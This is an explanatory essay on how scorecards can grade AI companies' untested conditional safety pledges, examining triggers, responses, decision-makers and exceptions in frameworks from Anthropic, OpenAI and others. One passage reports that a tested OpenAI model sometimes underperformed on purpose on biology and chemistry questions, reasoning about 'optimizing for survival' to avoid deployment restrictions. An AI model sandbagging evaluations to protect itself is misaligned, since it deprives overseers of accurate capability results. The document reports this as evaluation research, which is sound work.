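# Scoring AI companies' conditional safety pledges before they are tested

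## Conditional safety pledges and the scorecards that grade them

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised what they will do if those models become dangerous. They usually promise roughly that if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, they will have specific protections in place, and that if they cannot manage this, they will hold the model back or stop work on it. Outside groups grade these companies on safety, partly on the basis of these promises. For many of the promises, no model has yet developed the dangerous capability, so nobody has seen whether the company would do as it said.

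Companies publish these promises in a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Much of a framework covers routine business, such as how often the company tests its models, how it guards them against theft and who oversees the process. The conditional pledge, a promise of the form "if X happens, we will do Y", is the part that graders find difficult. Some writers call it an if-then commitment.

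### Why companies make promises conditional on danger

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, made the case for it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His worked example is a model that could help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. But if a model could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems from photographs of the work, anyone who could use the model would have access to that expertise.

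Karnofsky sets the danger level where a malicious person would have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon with the model's advice. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience. A company that adopts his commitment promises to deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It also promises to store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A company that cannot provide both protections should neither deploy nor keep such a model until it can. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first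 warning signs, before the model reaches the danger level.

The condition in a pledge is called its trigger. Here the trigger is the model's ability to coach a novice through building the weapon. Like this one, most triggers are capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a company says it will act. The response is what the company promises to do once a model meets the trigger. The company may promise to add safeguards, such as the tighter deployment and storage above, or to stop developing or deploying the model because the safeguards are inadequate. The second kind of promise is called a pause pledge. Until a model meets the trigger, either kind of promise is an untriggered pledge.

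Companies make these pledges conditional, rather than adding the protections now, partly because strong security and reliable refusals are expensive and hard to build, and they achieve little on a model that couldn't help a weapon-maker anyway. A conditional pledge also lets people agree on the same commitment when they disagree about when the danger will come. Someone who thinks a model will soon be able to coach a weapon-maker expects the pledge to produce serious protections soon, while someone who thinks that will never happen expects to pay for little beyond some testing.

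Karnofsky also describes practical benefits. People who design tests for dangerous abilities get a specific question to answer. A company that expects the ability to appear in a few years can plan its security hiring to be ready by then. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Companies that try these commitments voluntarily also learn which tests and protections are workable, which lawmakers will want to know if they later make the commitments compulsory.

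Karnofsky advocates conditional pledges but is fairly candid about their limits. He does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he doubts that testers can ever completely rule out that a model has a given dangerous ability. He also grants that careful companies might hold back while careless ones press on, so he accepts early pledges with an escape clause.

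A conditional pledge is easy to agree on because it requires so little on the day of signing. An executive who believes that the danger is remote can promise to stop and expect never to have to. An outsider therefore learns rather little from the signature about what the company would do later.

### From the first frameworks to Seoul

The idea came from ARC Evals, the research group now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR hoped that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own.

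The first company framework appeared on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if expert attackers could draw out any meaningful potential for that misuse. It pointed out that this went further than promising to run the attack tests. A company could keep a promise to run tests and then ignore the results. The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, Anthropic called this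 commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

OpenAI adopted its own framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024. OpenAI's early version, as Karnofsky describes it, rated models low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories. The company would deploy a model only if it rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or below. The framework therefore held at least two pledges, one to withhold a model from users and one to stop developing it, and a model could trigger the first without coming near the second. This makes "untriggered" a better label for a single pledge at a given date than for a whole framework. AI Lab Watch's 2025 post *I made a new safety scorecard* says that one company now described its safeguards as load-bearing, meaning that it relied on them to keep the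 risk down, and no longer only on the model's lack of ability.

Conditional pledges spread beyond the three early adopters in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt and said in the same release that regulation would have to accompany it.

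The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, lets each company set the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, as appropriate. Companies may also change their approach over time if they publicly explain why. Although sixteen companies signed the same text, their promises differ, because a company that sets its threshold very high has promised very little.

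Four more companies joined after Seoul. The companies' frameworks differ a good deal. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's had neither. The frameworks also keep changing. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by mid-2026 the index of METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1.

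### What sets an untriggered pledge apart

The Seoul signatories made several kinds of promise in one document. One, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, was unconditional and had a deadline. Graders had to wait for the deadline, after which anyone could check whether a signatory had published a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six organisations that had agreed to the commitments but published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

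The signatories also affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, guarding unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Whether a company follows these practices is a matter of fact, though a grader may have trouble finding out because companies keep some of their security arrangements private.

The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model has no date and describes nothing the company does today. The trigger may come next month or never. Until it does, a company that means the promise can look exactly the same from outside as one that doesn't. If no model has met the trigger, two years without a pause are not evidence of either good or bad faith.

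In practice, a single framework will mix different kinds of promises. A company may promise to test its models at set intervals and to pause if the results are bad enough. The testing is due immediately, whether or not the pause is ever triggered. In 2023, Anthropic promised to write its level 4 protections before it reached level 3. That deadline depended on what a model could do, so it had no fixed date. A grader has to separate these promises before scoring them.

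Explanations of plans and pledges conditional on competitors' conduct can both look like pledges conditional on danger, but they need to be handled separately. In a 2024 post, AI Lab Watch argues that companies should distinguish explaining what they plan to do in some situation from making a binding commitment to do it. It also suggests that when a safety measure is costly and does little good unless everyone adopts it, a company should commit to it on condition that all its leading competitors do the same. That condition could go unmet for years while the company's own models became very dangerous.

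### Four assessments

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts grade the companies in six domains, and each company's safety framework is only one part of the evidence they consider.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

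AI Lab Watch, a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scored each company on what it had done. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it reflects only what companies had done by then.

The fourth assessment is an academic paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the American government, nearly all in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Most of the commitments were to things a company could do at once, such as testing models and reporting their limitations, so the study is evidence about ordinary follow-through and only indirectly about untested pledges.

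### The grading problem

Suppose Companies A and B test their models in the same way for the ability to coach someone in making weapons, guard their model weights equally well, and have no model near the danger level. Only Company A has published a detailed pledge to pause if one of its models reaches that level without adequate safeguards. Should their scores differ, and by how much?

The first reason to distinguish A from B is that employees, journalists and regulators can hold A to its own written pledge, whereas B can decide on the day without telling anyone what it had previously intended. Karnofsky's planning benefit does not help A here, because by assumption A has done nothing that B has not. If the pledge had already led A to hire more security staff, a scorecard could credit that directly as present behaviour. Any further credit must be for what A will do later.

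Outsiders have reason to doubt that part. Companies face no penalty for breaking voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may itself encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. They score frameworks at face value and accept that this may overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate one with good internal practice and sparse documents, as B might be. There is also some basis for doubting A, since the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

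Grading A's pledge only after a model has triggered it may be too late. Aviation standards improved over decades as regulators learned from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global in scale, which would leave no such chance to learn. Investors, lawmakers and prospective employees also want to know beforehand which company is likelier to stop.

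If the pause pledge is worth ten points out of a hundred, the grader has to decide how many to give A. Giving all ten treats the promise as if A had already kept it, while giving none treats the two companies as identical even though only A has made a public promise. Any score in between depends on an estimate of how likely A is to keep its promise when it has never had to decide whether to do so.

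## Reading a pledge: trigger, response, decision-maker and exceptions

Estimating whether Company A would keep its promise first requires working out what keeping it would involve. Companies tend to pack several decisions into a sentence or two. For example, OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework, quoted by METR, that a model reaching a Critical capability threshold needs safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", even if the company has no plans to release it. The trigger is the Critical threshold, which OpenAI defines separately for each type of risk. The response is safeguards that must work during development. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage how small the risk must be, who decides whether it is small enough, or how long development may continue while the company builds the safeguards.

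A grader can ask the same questions about any pledge: what triggers it, how and how often the company checks for the trigger, what the company will then do, by what date, who decides, and what would excuse the company from acting. A vague answer to any of them gives the company leeway later.

The grader also has to check which version of a framework is in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. METR and SaferAI compared texts from 2025, including version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on its framework again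 in August. The wording that METR and SaferAI quote from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI therefore dates from 2025, and some of it may have changed since.

### Triggers an outsider could check

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the most measurable triggers. As quoted by Stelling and colleagues, it requires models to bring about "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. If a step of that size took ten months in 2024, it would now have to take two. Because the base year is fixed and the ratio is a number, an outsider who tracked release dates and test scores could roughly estimate how close OpenAI was, though people could still argue about what counts as a generation. And because the pace has to last several months, OpenAI would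 know for certain that it had crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress.

Anthropic chose a lower trigger for much the same danger, so it can be met earlier. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold scale-up overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

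The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the acceleration shows up in its data, but they make the trigger depend on a forecast. Careful drafting left less room for disagreement about whether the threshold had been met, but did not eliminate it. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a document dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met it. Both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's rate of progress. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's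 models of mid-July were already past the threshold.

Other triggers describe a behaviour without giving a number. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that such a model, given the right tools and access, can discover new security flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a human directing each stage. An expert could test for that, though two experts might disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "well-protected".

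Weaker triggers rely on undefined terms. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm", and Stelling and colleagues mark it down for defining neither term. Quantitative thresholds also help very little if the company doesn't have to act when a model reaches them. xAI named thresholds of this kind but said only that it "may utilize" them, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach to xAI's deployment decisions.

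The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages checkable triggers by asking signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. A company that follows the code will therefore always have at least one untriggered level to score.

### Pairing a danger sign with a safety standard

SaferAI's researchers look for two kinds of indicator in a framework. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for how dangerous a model has become, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. A framework should pair them, so that when a risk indicator reaches a stated level, the company must bring the paired control indicator to a stated level or pause.

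In Karnofsky's example of a model that coaches novice weapon-makers, the risk indicator might be the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help. The control indicator might be the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model past its refusals) that succeed. A company could then promise that once 10 percent of novices complete the procedure, it will keep the jailbreak success rate below 1 percent or withdraw the model. The company should also show that, when 10 percent of novices can complete the procedure, a 1 percent jailbreak success rate would leave no more risk than it has said it will accept.

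No company had published anything like that when Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks. On quantitative risk indicators, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less, usually because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 10 percent on quantitative control indicators for deployment, which cover safeguards against misuse by users. Most companies scored higher on the qualitative indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50 percent for describing their danger levels, and OpenAI scored 75 percent for describing its deployment safeguards. It set targets for resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting some access to vetted users. Meta scored 10 percent for describing its deployment safeguards because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining the phrase.

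Security against theft was a partial exception. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to the numbered security levels of RAND, an American research institute, and scored 50 percent for a quantitative standard. Only one other company scored above zero on that measure. Protections against models that pursue dangerous aims of their own were the least specified. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for stating the standard these protections had to meet. Nine companies scored 10 percent or less for showing that their danger signs and safety standards matched.

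A company can also be precise about the trigger but vague about the response. OpenAI stood out for its numerical self-improvement trigger, yet it received the lowest score, 10 percent, on specifying what level of security would be sufficient. An outsider could estimate when the trigger had been met but would have little idea whether OpenAI had kept its pledge.

These scores describe 2025 texts, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic gave a more exact figure for dangerous acceleration in research, but it no longer defines future safeguards by specific lists of controls and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. A grader who applied SaferAI's pairing to the current policy would probably find the risks defined more clearly than the controls.

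### How often the company looks

A company that rarely tests its models can meet a trigger without noticing. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Anthropic's version 2.2 combined a time limit with a limit on growth in computing power, and Stelling and colleagues gave it full marks for that. The combination is sensible because a model can improve suddenly between scheduled tests, and better tools can improve it after training without setting off the computing limit. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on how often they would test.

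Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. If it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed, it also promises a separate analysis within 30 days. This deadline is firm, but it runs from Anthropic's own determination, and nobody outside the company sees when that is made.

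The testers' effort also matters, because a trigger usually concerns what a model can do, which ordinary prompts may not reveal. Five of the twelve companies scored zero on explaining how their testing would match a real attacker's efforts. OpenAI, which described several methods, scored 90 percent.

### What the company will do, and by when

Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" for models at the Critical level, which is about as strong as a response can be. OpenAI also said that it does not deploy models at its lower threshold, High, until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Amazon's promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one of its thresholds is weaker, because almost any safeguard would fit that description.

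A grader who reads Anthropic's current policy too quickly could easily credit the company with promises it expressly declines to make. A table in the policy lists capability thresholds on the left, Anthropic's own plans in the middle, and recommendations for the whole industry on the right. The most demanding standards are among the industry recommendations. At the automated-research threshold, for instance, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

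Some of Anthropic's own plans are fairly specific. For models that could help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as robust as a named set of filters it already uses. At the automated-research threshold, it plans to develop its in-house attack testing until its staff are better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Other plans are looser, such as "moonshot" security research projects, for which the policy gives no completion date. Anthropic sets more detailed goals in a separate roadmap, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

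Few pledges give a calendar date, so graders have to look for an event that serves as the deadline. A model's release works well, because anyone can see when safeguards promised before release are due. Models that a company uses only in-house have no such event, so vague timing is a bigger problem. In the superseded version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. An outsider would struggle to tell when the company had broken this promise.

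### Who decides

Somebody has to declare that a model has met the trigger and that the response is adequate. Of the 12 companies, 9 scored 50 percent or more for defining how they make decisions about development and deployment. G42, an Emirati company, went further than most by setting up a four-member governance board and identifying the members by job title, including its general counsel. SaferAI rated that arrangement at 90 percent, though SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework.

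At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Who decides at Google DeepMind is less clear, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of its executives. A named decision-maker may not be independent. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can decide without the safety group that advises them. But when a decision-maker is named, outsiders at least know whom to ask when a deadline passes.

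### The small words that let a company off

xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It would break no promise by leaving the system on. Had it written "will", it would still have decided for itself which risks were unjustifiable, but it would have owed the public an explanation for each one that it let pass. Stelling and colleagues score discretionary wording below firm commitments for this reason.

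But a grader should check what each verb applies to, not just count the verbs. Google DeepMind listed deployment protections that it "may include" when a model reaches a threshold for misuse. If a company has firmly promised to contain a danger, leaving itself a choice of methods does little harm and may be wise. "May" is a problem when it applies to the containment itself. Amazon's "will" commits the company to act but doesn't specify the action.

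Clauses about competitors create a larger exception. Meta defined its critical threshold by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had listed. If a rival has already released a model that gives weapon-makers the same help, Meta's model is no longer unique in that respect, and Meta's promise to stop development may never apply. Two companies with such clauses could each cite the other's model as a reason not to stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

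If a pledge fixes its comparison at a past date, rivals can't raise the trigger by releasing dangerous models. OpenAI measured the help that a model gives to novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. But OpenAI, and Anthropic in version 2.2 of its policy, also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards relative to competitors' practices. Rivals' behaviour could therefore still weaken the response, which a grader who checks only the trigger would miss.

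Since February 2026, competitors have had a much bigger place in Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
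- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

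That leaves out the case in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise a delay in that case and says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Yet this is the case that concerns Anthropic most, and the one it gives as its reason for the change. It writes that a careful developer might one day pause while others press on, which has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

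The definition of "highly capable" narrows the pledge further. If a model could replace a world-leading specialist in designing a new biological weapon but could not greatly speed up AI research, the policy would call for safeguards, but neither promise of delay would apply. The promises also apply only when the evidence is clear or strong, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

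Anthropic did make the exit somewhat harder to use. If it goes ahead partly because its competitors would create the danger anyway, it has to describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must explicitly approve the report. The public record this leaves makes the exit better than one a company can use without disclosing it.

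### Promises to stop if everyone stops

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute examined the conditions and found that a pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in several countries including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies committed to pausing first, and they left open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

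A grader can answer almost none of the listed questions from these endorsements. Their one merit is to show governments that the companies would not object in principle to an agreement. But if no agreement ever comes, each company can develop whatever it likes without breaking its promise. A company may be very likely to honour an agreement but unlikely ever to have to do so. A scorecard that records "supports a pause" both for one of these companies and for a company that has promised to stop by itself therefore merges two very different commitments.

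### Why companies want room to move

One of the two main reasons companies give for flexible wording is that the science is young. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed, and that listing the controls for future models in advance proved too rigid. Microsoft likewise preferred qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while people are still learning how to assess these risks. The difficulty is real, as shown by Anthropic's revisions to its definition of dangerous acceleration in April 2026 and again in July. In July it had to decide whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI sped up research a great deal but overall progress stayed steady. It decided that the threshold would not, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

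The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to build protections while others went ahead, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

The critics do not dispute that the science is uncertain. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but point out that it limits what outsiders can assess before the danger arrives, when they most need to. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are harsher, calling the competitor conditions and the weaker pause pledges a "moving goalpost".

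Each of the companies' reasons for being vague excuses only some of the vagueness. Uncertain science is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a poor reason to leave open whether the company will stop if the tests go badly. Competition is a reason not to promise to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why a pledge would leave the trigger undefined or the decision-maker unnamed. A company could promise a specific outcome and leave the methods open, and Anthropic's demand for a "strong argument" is partly an attempt to do that. But Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments, which is a weakness. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally decide.

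### What precise wording is worth

A precise pledge lets outsiders tell when the company has broken it and predict what the company is supposed to do at a given point. Stelling and colleagues found that the vague commitments in most frameworks made both difficult, and concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own learning than for holding companies to account.

But a clearly defined threshold can still be set at the wrong level of danger. SaferAI's criteria reward a company for defining its thresholds, and its researchers acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous ability before release. The research-speed triggers show why a grader should calculate how much progress each threshold allows. If a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up, as in Anthropic's illustration, progress at double speed means an 81-fold scale-up in twelve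 months. OpenAI's trigger requires five times the 2024 speed, which on the same assumption would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold. The conversion is rough, since OpenAI counts generations of models and Anthropic counts overall capability. Still, a company whose progress had tripled in speed would be well past Anthropic's trigger and far short of OpenAI's, even though both are clearly stated.

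A promised response can also be precise but require too little. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. Anyone could check whether it had published the definition, but poorly designed tests would have satisfied the promise. Anthropic's current plan for models that could help with known weapons is to maintain or improve its existing protections. That gives the public a useful minimum, but it requires little that Anthropic wasn't already doing.

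Defenders of conditional pledges can fairly reply that a pledge isn't flawed just because a company gives up little to keep it. Such a pledge is supposed to encourage companies to prepare early enough that they never have to stop. The company deserves credit for having safeguards ready if they would contain the danger. Otherwise, it could meet the literal terms of its pledge and still release the dangerous model.

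## Deciding whether a pledge has been triggered

Before a grader can treat a pledge as untriggered, someone, usually the company being graded, has to establish that no model has met the trigger. The company sets the danger level, tests its own models, interprets the results and chooses how much to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for one coding model, gives a typical example. OpenAI's leaders and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed earlier models' test results and determined that none had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity.

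If a company has announced nothing about a threshold, it may have tested and found nothing, never tested, or kept the result to itself. A pledge can be in any of seven states:

| State | Evidence for it | What a grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and not reached | Published results for the company's most capable model, with enough detail to judge the tests | Treat the pledge as untriggered, and note the model and date |
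| Not tested | No reported test for this danger, or tests only on older models | Record the trigger as unknown and mark the company down for testing |
| Result not published | The company mentions a test but gives only its conclusion, or nothing | Record the trigger as unknown unless an outside evaluator saw the results and agrees |
| Reached and acknowledged | The company's own statement | Stop scoring the promise and grade what the company did |
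| Safeguards applied as a precaution | The company adds the promised safeguards and explains that it could not rule the threshold out | Grade the safeguards, and leave open whether the model reached the threshold |
| Reached according to outsiders, but disputed | Outsiders cite results or wording, and the company disagrees | Record both readings and what would settle the matter |
| Threshold moved before it was reached | Two versions of the framework with different thresholds | Check the model against the old threshold as well as the new one |

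### How much a negative result tells a grader

OpenAI defined its High threshold for AI self-improvement as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. It tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could reproduce code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, and whether it could diagnose 20 real problems that had each held up a major project by at least a day. The model did about as well as its predecessor on the code changes and slightly worse on the diagnoses, and OpenAI ruled High out. A grader can reasonably record "tested and not reached", because OpenAI published the threshold, the tests and the results. But comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't show how far either is from a mid-career engineer.

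It helps if the company reports how close the model came to the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recalls that the company had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need no extra protection. The company had also noted some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, and warned that later models might soon approach or cross the threshold. A grader who read that warning would have known to check the next release.

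Models can also make a negative result less reliable. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed its biological threshold. Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes did worse than it could on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

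An outside reviewer can help, but a grader should check what the reviewer concluded. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026), which had seen some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim, and expected Anthropic to update the public version of its report. A poorly supported claim may still be true, so a grader shouldn't move the pledge to "reached" on such a finding. But the finding is a good reason not to accept "not reached" on the company's word.

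### Safeguards applied as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined whether the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 clearly did better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and some outside experts who tested it said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic found that it was not close to the threshold. Anthropic explained that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

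As Anthropic described its policy at the time, a model needed the higher protections if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Anthropic had not determined that for Opus 4, so on this reading the protections were already due, and a grader can assess them as the response to a trigger. But the word "precautionary" suggests that Anthropic did more than it had to, and in the same announcement Anthropic presented the decision as one its policy allowed rather than required.

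A rule like this makes the company show that a model is safely below the threshold, so weak or slow testing no longer excuses it from acting. It also gives the company a reason to build protections early. Anthropic wanted its protections working before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

The drawback is that the company can leave the underlying question unanswered indefinitely, and other promises may depend on the answer. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment because it was only treating Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, but that deadline never arrives if nobody declares a model to be at level 3. A grader should therefore apply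 the company's working classification to every pledge that depends on it. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the grader should check at each new edition whether they are still in place.

OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026 and published more of its reasoning. It had found three skills in every past cyberattack that did severe harm: finding serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It had chosen a test for each skill and set a cut-off score, which it called a canary threshold. A model had to pass all three tests to be rated High, but passing did not guarantee that rating, because the tests were easier than attacking a well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, while GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex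 completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, the score rose only from 87 to 90 percent.

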